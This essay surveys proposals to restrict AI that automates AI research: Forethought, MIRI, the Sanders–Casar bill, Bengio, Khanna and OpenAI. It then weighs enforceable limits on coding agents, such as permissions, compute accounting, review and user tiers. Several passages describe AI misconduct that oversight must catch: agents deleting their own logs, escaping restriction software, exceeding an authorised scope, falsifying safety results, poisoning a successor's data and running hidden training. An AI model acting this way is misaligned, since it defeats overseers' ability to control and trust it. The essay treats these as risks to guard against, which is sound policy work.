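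Neither version specifies exactly which capabilities would be illegal. Forethought compares this to fraud, which governments prohibit even though no statute can list every form of it. Only a few companies could afford training runs of this size, so inspectors could test each model at intervals during training or work inside the company. Executives who broke the law would risk prison or a ban on further training, and they could make large profits without breaking it.

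As the analogy to fraud suggests, a law can be useful without a perfect definition. But fraud usually involves an intention to deceive, while a company could produce a model that can do AI research by accident. A large model trained to maintain business software would learn to read error messages, run experiments and fix programs, and those skills also apply to the programs used to train AI. The company would then have broken the second version of the law without aiming at AI research. A reader of the proposal also doubted that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that meaningfully automates AI R&D.

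Forethought acknowledges that the rules might miss some dangerous capabilities, and that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model to give it a prohibited capability. Fine-tuning is an especially serious problem for coding, because training material is much easier to find than it is for dangerous biology. Someone could fine-tune a lawful model that programs well, using far less compute than the limit, and get a better research assistant than the law meant to allow.

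Forethought also wants governments to pay for helpful AI, with grants, prizes or advance promises to buy it. Its examples include AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. These tools would help people respond to fast progress without contributing to it directly, although building them would still require writing software.

### Halts and pauses

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The agreement would limit compute and restrict research. The researchers believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that a halt is the only acceptable response. They add that others might support a halt for different reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or misuse.

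The limits on compute and AI research belong together because research reduces the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. If AI agents doubled the pace of algorithmic research over the same period, it would take about 1.4 × 10²², some 700 times below a cap of 10²⁵. A coding agent that never trains a large model could therefore undermine the cap by finding better training methods in small experiments.

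The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most detailed attempt to put such ideas into American law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure each year. Until that department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released.

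In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define the superintelligence they would ban to include any AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of people across a broad range of tasks. This partly addresses the fine-tuning problem that Forethought admits. It also makes developers responsible for modifications that nobody has made yet, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

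Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to it, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six, and it would count internal use as deployment.

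This would restrict the payroll company more than it might expect. Assume its agent runs on a released model above the compute limit. During the pause, the company couldn't fine-tune the model at step 5, even on payslips. It's unclear whether rewriting the scaffold at step 4 would count as modifying the system. The small classifier at step 3 would be far below the limit. But if the underlying model could automate AI research, the company couldn't lawfully possess it, so the agent would have to stop all its work, even fixing tax rules.

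Reason objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The magazine also points to the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have. Representative Ro Khanna, who supports the bill, gave a conflicting account. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports him saying that the bill would specifically target self-improving AI and that no such technology was available yet.

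In November, after METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and suggested a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would avoid the fight over a new government department, but it would need the definition that the longer bill lacks.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that voters gave the Democrats a mandate to act on AI, but that it isn't yet clear how they will use it. The existing bill was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump's administration opposes compulsory licensing of new models, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override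 a veto.

### Keeping people in the loop

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, BOL News reports. He argued that AI systems shouldn't independently develop more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. The ban would allow coding assistants, automated experiments and AI-designed training methods as long as people remained properly involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that fully autonomous improvement isn't happening yet, so by their account the ban wouldn't restrict their current work.

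The proposal is easier to accept than *A Narrow Path* because it would sacrifice less, but the word "fully" makes it easier to evade. If building a successor takes 10,000 decisions and an engineer approves only the last one, after reading a summary written by an AI, the company could deny that the loop was fully autonomous because a person took part. Human involvement can also shrink without disappearing, as human review did at the company with the "2x" coding mandate. Bengio's phrase "meaningful human oversight" sets a higher standard than participation, but a law would have to define what a meaningful review involves.

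Other critics doubted that governments could enforce the ban, because they would have to monitor training systems and computing around the world. Bengio accepts that the problem is international. In an AFP interview, published by The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compared it to nuclear weapons and called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards.

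Khanna's own planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would set a similar limit. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. On television, Khanna gave a simpler definition, "AI that can train itself". The payroll agent at step 5 could meet the simpler definition if it started the fine-tuning on its own initiative. It wouldn't meet the definition in the article, because it would still have the same objective of getting people's pay right.

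The planned bill also includes criminal penalties for developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. These acts are much easier to identify than self-improvement, and the penalties could affect coding agents. The payroll agent's log is part of its scaffold, so an agent with permission to rewrite the scaffold could remove the log while tidying up. The company would have good reason to deny the agent access to such files, whatever the law eventually said about self-improvement.

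Several organisations have asked for limits without specifying which work they would cover. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. Its signatories complain that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to turn these into a common threshold that independent bodies verify. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, supports an immediate limit on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asks governments to invest in technology for verifying how people use AI hardware. A common threshold would make companies easier to compare, but if it copied their present definitions, it would sort coding tasks no better than those definitions do.

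### A ceiling on general ability

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would limit how far AI may surpass people, without singling out coding or AI research. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want the limits to apply across the industry. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what their models do, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved.

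OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model assigns two words probabilities of ½ and ⅛, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

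Using perplexity avoids having to decide whether a task counts as AI research, but it has weaknesses that matter particularly for coding agents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI therefore suggests using other evaluations as well. Perplexity would also miss gains from a better scaffold, so the payroll agent at step 4 could become much more capable while its model's perplexity stayed the same.

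The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would let a careful company take precautions without falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development.

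### Where the proposals draw the line

| Proposal | Coding it allows | Where the line lies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Any bounded task, including AI R&D | Between bounded services and open-ended agents | People who commission and monitor the services |
| Tool AI | Capable coding tools under human control | Where high autonomy, generality and intelligence combine | Regulators and certifiers |
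| *A Narrow Path* | Ordinary coding, and trivial help with AI development | A "major role" in improving AI | Governments |
| Forethought | Anything except large training runs aimed at automating AI R&D or other catastrophic technologies | Compute and purpose together | An international project |
| MIRI draft agreement | Work outside the restricted research | Development towards superintelligence | Countries that join |
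| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Coding with released systems that lack the listed traits | Training compute, and the capacity to automate AI R&D | A new US department |
| Bengio's ban | AI-assisted coding and research with real human oversight | Full autonomy | Governments, through treaties and institutions |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Coding and research with human input | Self-improvement without human input | A new US agency |
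| OpenAI's limits | Any, by a model below the next limit | Overall ability and the state of safeguards | Left open |

Only *A Narrow Path* tries to sort coding tasks by how much they contribute to better AI, and its critics found the line hardest to draw there. Forethought and the American bills assess the model or the training run instead of each task. This is easier to administer, but the payroll agent's permission then depends on abilities it may never use. Bengio's line is the closest to one a company could apply during ordinary work, because a manager can see whether a person reviewed a change, although the quality of the review is harder to judge.

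### The cost to safety research

Any limit on AI research may also slow the research that makes AI safer. OpenAI says that AI already speeds up parts of creating and aligning its models, BOL News reports. AlphaEvolve has also improved the probes that detect dangerous requests. The rules proposed in *A Narrow Path* would have to specify whether a better probe counts as improving the AI or only as guarding it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also changes its weights, just as any other training does.

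The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill includes a ban on modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems. Read literally, this would stop a developer from repairing a released model found to help with biological weapons, though the developer could still withdraw the model or filter its answers. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause would begin before the agency was ready.

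The table uses invented figures to show when losing automated safety research would matter. Suppose that, if people did all the work, superintelligence would be six years away and the research needed to make it safe would take ten. In the table, "twice as fast" describes work done with help from AI.

| Policy | Superintelligence possible after | Safety research ready after |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help for either | 6 years | 10 years |
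| Both twice as fast | 3 years | 5 years |
| Only safety research twice as fast | 6 years | 5 years |
| Development halted, no AI help | 6 years after the halt ends | 10 years |

If both kinds of research speed up equally, safety research still finishes too late. An exemption for safety work succeeds in this example, but only if the exempted work doesn't also speed up development. A faster training program would not meet that condition. A halt that starts now succeeds without AI help if it lasts more than four years, because six years of development work would still remain when it ended. A halt that ends after three years fails. People who doubt that governments could maintain a halt for long enough therefore have more reason to want the exemption.

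Yudkowsky and Soares reject the exemption for a different reason. They argue that developers would need to have already aligned any AI capable enough to solve alignment, and that people would struggle to tell whether its proposals were safe. Their objection is strong when the AI produces an argument that a successor has no dangerous goals, because a mistaken or deceptive argument could look convincing.

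The case against exempting safety research is weaker when people can check the results. If an AI finds a question that gets past a filter, a tester can enter the same question to confirm that it works. A new probe can be scored on examples that its designer never saw. Work like this doesn't require anyone to trust the AI's judgment, and some of it doesn't change any model's weights. An exemption limited to attacking safeguards, building monitors and proving things about ordinary software would preserve a useful part of automated safety research. It would leave out training new models to be safer, which developers would probably most want to keep.

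Aguirre would accept a delay even in the benefits he considers most valuable. He calls slower progress towards curing diseases "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, while a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible. The exceptions are the people who would die of those diseases in the meantime, and their number depends on how much medical progress would come from tools that all these proposals allow.

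## Which limits on a coding system can be enforced?

A limit is enforceable only if somebody can tell when the system has broken it, preferably before the system does any harm. A company or regulator can limit a coding system's stated purpose, individual requests, finished programs, resources or users. All of these limits leave programming skill in the model because it is so hard to remove. The table gives an example of each limit for the payroll agent.

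| Where the limit applies | Example for the payroll agent | What an inspector can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | For maintaining payroll software only | Licences, manuals and advertisements |
| Individual request | No requests to train a model | Prompts, and the code the model writes in reply |
| Finished output | A person approves each new tool | The program and its test results |
| Resources | The agent can't change its own weights | File permissions, network traffic and processor use |
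| User | Only verified payroll firms may use it | Identity documents, accounts and contracts |

### Stated purpose

The EU AI Act already gives a large role to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. According to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider sets this purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An inspector can therefore establish it by reading these documents. The concept comes from product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* suggests that it might largely determine which companies bear the Act's heaviest duties.

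If a customer started using the payroll agent to screen job applicants, an inspector could compare that use with the manual. Wang and colleagues note that a company legally becomes the provider of a system it has deployed if it changes the system's purpose or substantially modifies it. The customer would then be responsible for a recruitment system, even though it bought a payroll system.

A limit based on stated purpose restricts the agent's five steps much less, because they all serve payroll. Rewriting the scaffold and fine-tuning the model could still count as a substantial modification if these changes affected the system's compliance with the Act's rules for high-risk AI, but software that only calculates wages may not be high-risk.

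The Act treats general-purpose models separately. A model is general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task well, however it is sold, so calling it a payroll model wouldn't exempt its developer. A general-purpose AI *system* is one that uses such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The payroll agent arguably fits this definition if it has a command line, but perhaps not if it has only a fixed payroll menu.

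The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. At that stage, an AI company might already be using such a model to build its next one.

### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can strengthen a purpose limit by also approving the ways in which a system may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But it can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies and, if the FDA approves the plan, make them without applying again. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the changes,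 explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their impact.

In the December 2024 edition of this guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. One invented example is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still detects real emergencies about as well. If the new version passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it.

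In another version of the example, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins, which the old model couldn't do. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A manufacturer may need a new authorisation even for a change that is in its plan. In a different example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one it promised to use.

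These plans suit the patient monitor because its alarms are easy to score. Evaluators can compare the alarms with what happened to the patients, and count missed emergencies and false alarms the same way for every new version. A coding agent writes whatever program somebody needs next, so its plan would have to either describe tools before anyone knew they were needed or use a phrase such as "tools for payroll", which adds little to the stated purpose.

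Unexpected abilities matter more in a coding agent than in a patient monitor, which can still only sound an alarm even if it learns to predict emergencies. A coding agent that learns to train better models could start training them immediately, whether or not its manufacturer had advertised the ability.

Some parts of the payroll agent would fit a change plan, though. The payslip classifier at step 3 has a measurable error rate, so the company could allow monthly retraining as long as each version did at least as well as the last on payslips an accountant had checked. At step 4, the plan could let the agent add past bugs to its memory but not alter its control loop. Step 5 would be much harder to approve in advance, because tests on payslips wouldn't show how fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour on other tasks. The plan would need tests of those too.

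### Individual requests

A developer can have a filter check each request and refuse those outside the domain. The filter's input is the user's words, any code that comes with them and the model's reply. It could probably recognise most requests to train a model, but it would have difficulty identifying what kind of model the code was for. The table compares a program that trains a bank's fraud classifier with one that trains a language model.

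| Part of the program | Fraud classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Load the examples | Card payments | Web pages and books |
| Turn them into numbers | Amounts, times and shop codes | Numbered pieces of words |
| Build the network | Usually small, with two possible answers | Large, with tens of thousands of possible answers |
| Measure the error | −log *p* | −log *p* |
| Calculate how to adjust each weight | Standard software | The same software |
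| Adjust the weights, save them and repeat | A short loop | The same loop, spread over many processors |

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If the classifier assigns a fraudulent payment an 80% probability of fraud, the error is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. A language model that assigns the correct next word a probability of 80% has the same error.

The programs therefore differ mainly in their data and size, and a user can leave both out of the request. The user could ask for a program that trains a network on any sequence of numbers, then choose the numbers later. They could also ask separately for a data loader, a training loop and a way to run the loop on several processors, each of which many ordinary companies need.

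A rule against all model training would stop the payroll agent at step 5, but it would also block training the harmless classifier at step 3. The company could instead forbid only programs that change the agent's own weights, but the same program might train either model, depending on a file name that somebody fills in later. Both rules would probably miss step 4, since editing a scaffold is ordinary programming.

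Strict filters also obstruct people with good reasons to ask. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both look for weaknesses in software. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests of the kind that security researchers make. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model with its usual safeguards, completed 1.5% of them, while a specialised version with fewer restrictions completed 95%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure how many attackers get around the filter. They suggest that a developer can block most of a subject if it is willing to turn away honest users.

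### Finished programs

A finished program gives a reviewer more to examine than a request does. The payroll company could require a human reviewer to approve every tool before the agent uses it. At step 2, the reviewer might notice that the new tool can collect pages from any website, and have the agent restrict it to the tax authority's site. At step 4, the reviewer could reject a new scaffold that no longer kept a log.

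The drawback is that review takes time. Suppose an engineer needs three hours to write a typical tool and half an hour to review one properly. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can approve 16 tools. That is six times as many as the same person could write, but a faster agent wouldn't raise the number. If the agent wrote a hundred tools a day, the company would need more than six full-time reviewers. It would be tempted to review less instead, which is what the company with the "2x" coding mandate did.

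The company could save time by reviewing only the tools that the agent keeps. It would then have to run the agent's throwaway scripts on a machine with no network connection and no access to the scaffold or weights, because a script can do damage before the agent deletes it.

Software can help with reviewing but can't reliably do all of it. In 1953 Henry Rice proved, in effect, that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will behave in a particular way. An automatic checker for "programs that train a model" must therefore miss some of them, reject some harmless programs or leave some cases undecided. Rejecting every doubtful program is safe, but it gives human reviewers more appeals.

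Human approval is weakest at step 5, where the output is a new set of weights. A reviewer can read the fine-tuning program and test the new model, but approving the weights themselves provides very little assurance, because nobody can read billions of numbers and tell what the model will do.

In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a red line barring any AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that it remains unclear what would make that approval meaningful. I think the person approving a change would need, at a minimum, enough time to understand it and the authority to refuse it.

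### Processors, files and connections

Resources are easier to measure than purposes. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

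Take a legal limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill. A model with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens needs

6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is roughly a millionth of the limit. A processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over an hour. To reach the limit, a thousand of these processors would have to run for about 39 days. An inspector has a reasonable chance of finding a thousand processors through sales records or electricity use, but very little chance of noticing one processor that is busy for an hour.

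The limit would allow every step in the payroll example. The payslip classifier would be much smaller than the model above. If the agent's own model has 100 billion weights and its logs contain 10 million tokens, training on the logs once at step 5 takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or six millionths of the limit. A law could cover step 5 by counting the compute used to train the original model, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, but it would then cover trivial fine-tuning too.

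A limit on training compute does not cover scaffold changes, because rewriting a control loop involves no training. It also does not cover the small experiments that lead to more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms weaken the limit. A research agent could train 800,000 models of the small size above before their combined compute reached the limit for a single run. A compute limit can also burden harmless work such as climate modelling, as Wang and colleagues note.

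The payroll company can do better by limiting access to files and connections. It can store the scaffold and weights where the agent has no permission to change them, which prevents steps 4 and 5 however the agent words or justifies them. It can also block every website except the tax authority's, so that the tool from step 2 collects only tax tables. An inspector can check the permissions and review the log of blocked attempts. The agent can still suggest improvements to its scaffold for an engineer to make.

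These restrictions rely on software that a capable coding system may be able to defeat, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. They also stop applying to a program once it leaves the company's computers. An employee could copy the tool from step 2 to a laptop at home, change the address and collect property records.

### Verified users

Developers can also give some users abilities that they withhold from others. OpenAI says it has done this for cybersecurity since February 2026, when it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who verified their identity had fewer security requests refused, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers with stricter verification and greater capabilities. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, offering Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools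 to verified users* (2026).

An access tier can change what people may do with a model without changing the model itself. For example, OpenAI gave verified defenders more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5 so that they could analyse malware and check security patches. It reserved a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work such as authorised attempts to break into a system.

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for people who test whether attacks work. Red-tier users must verify their identity and sign legal statements that their use is authorised before they can use the restricted model, according to Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*. OpenAI also considers an applicant's intended use, so access still partly depends on a stated purpose.

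OpenAI added further limits when it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November. It monitors cyber tasks, checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. In tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, the model went outside the set scope in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own results, but they are some of the most encouraging evidence that training can help a model respect a declared scope.

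User tiers would be harder to apply to AI R&D than to security testing. A security tester can show that a system's owner agreed to the test, but no owner can give similar permission to speed up AI progress. OpenAI can check that a customer isn't a criminal, but in AI R&D the users to worry about are the leading developers, who are best placed to accelerate the research and would be approving their own access.

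Tiers could still slow the spread of research agents. A developer might let everyone train small classifiers but reserve its strongest research agent for organisations that accept monitoring and outside inspection. This would keep the agent from some careless or hostile users, but it would also give a few approved organisations a larger advantage. The payroll company would pass most identity checks, and its agent could still fine-tune itself at step 5 unless the tier also restricted that.

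AI developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model or its output to build competing models, a limit that sounds closer to AI R&D. The payroll company doesn't compete with any AI developer, so such a clause would probably allow all five steps. The clause could stop a rival laboratory from using the model for research, but it wouldn't stop the developer from using the model to build a successor. The developer would also struggle to detect breaches, because it can see what customers ask for but usually not what they do with the answers.

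A clause against using the model to improve *any* AI system would be closer to a domain limit. Read literally, it would forbid step 4, along with a lot of routine work on other people's chatbots and spam filters. The developer could exempt small models and minor changes, but would then need to define "small" and "minor".

### Forbidden precursors

Some campaigners would define the AI they want to ban by its outcome, as anything that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a law could not be enforced in time, since nobody could prove that a system met the definition until the disaster had happened. The essay recommends defining dangerous precursors in advance and making companies liable for creating them, regardless of intent.

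The essay takes nuclear arms control as its model, which uses measurable thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile range of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. It offers autonomous replication and systematic deception as possible equivalents for AI, but only as illustrations. It warns that if specialists don't work out better ones, legislators will choose compute because it is easy to measure, and companies' lawyers will then find ways to stay just inside the limit, as multinationals do with tax law.

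The essay somewhat overstates the case against broad definitions. Dangerous driving is illegal even when nobody crashes, and European fines for inadequate data security, one of the essay's own examples, depend on a judgment about what is adequate. But these laws work partly because courts can correct their mistakes in later cases, and the essay is right that a mistake about an extinction risk may be impossible to correct.

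Precise rules can also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues describe how European rules on genetically modified crops covered only one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and possibly greater risks. An AI law that covered only one method of fine-tuning could similarly lead developers to use another.

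Deception is also much harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium. For coding systems, I think the most practical precursors to restrict are forms of access. A law could forbid giving an AI system the power to change its own weights or edit the log of its actions without a person's approval. An inspector could check whether the payroll agent had either power without judging how capable it was. An engineer could still approve the agent's fine-tuning every Friday without reviewing it, so the law would also need a standard for meaningful approval.

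### Oversight inside AI companies

The payroll company can deny its agent access to model weights and still get its software repaired, but an AI company's research agents often need to start training runs to do their job. Clymer and colleagues therefore focus on what developers should know about their own agents' work. They based their recommendations on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government.

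One proposal is to have the first safeguards ready by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. It defines this as the point where giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the details of training and testing that affect safety, and have tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute. Before agents can bring about catastrophic capabilities quickly and with little human help, developers should also be ready to warn their governments promptly and to protect their software from theft, including theft by the agents.

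To detect an unauthorised training run, a company needs a record of the authorised ones. It could then compare the processor time those runs used with the total time used. Suppose a thousand processors run for a day and authorised runs account for 96% of the time. The remaining 960 processor-hours would be enough to train over 850 models of the 100-million-weight size above. The comparison would easily expose a large secret run, but a small one could be mistaken for failed jobs or rounding errors. Clymer and colleagues suggest compute limits on individual experiments as a further control.

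An agent can also do harm within an approved experiment without using any extra compute. It might falsify a safety result or add misleading examples to a successor's training data. Clymer and colleagues recommend monitoring training data and experimental code for signs of this, using methods that would work even if the agents tried to defeat them. They also advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

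All of this depends on records that outsiders can't normally see. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British government institutes tested models before release but had no way to track models that companies used only internally. The paper proposes continuous evaluation of internal models and interviews or surveys of technical staff. Inspectors with that access could ask for the list of approved training runs and check it against the processor records. They would still have to judge whether those runs should have been approved.
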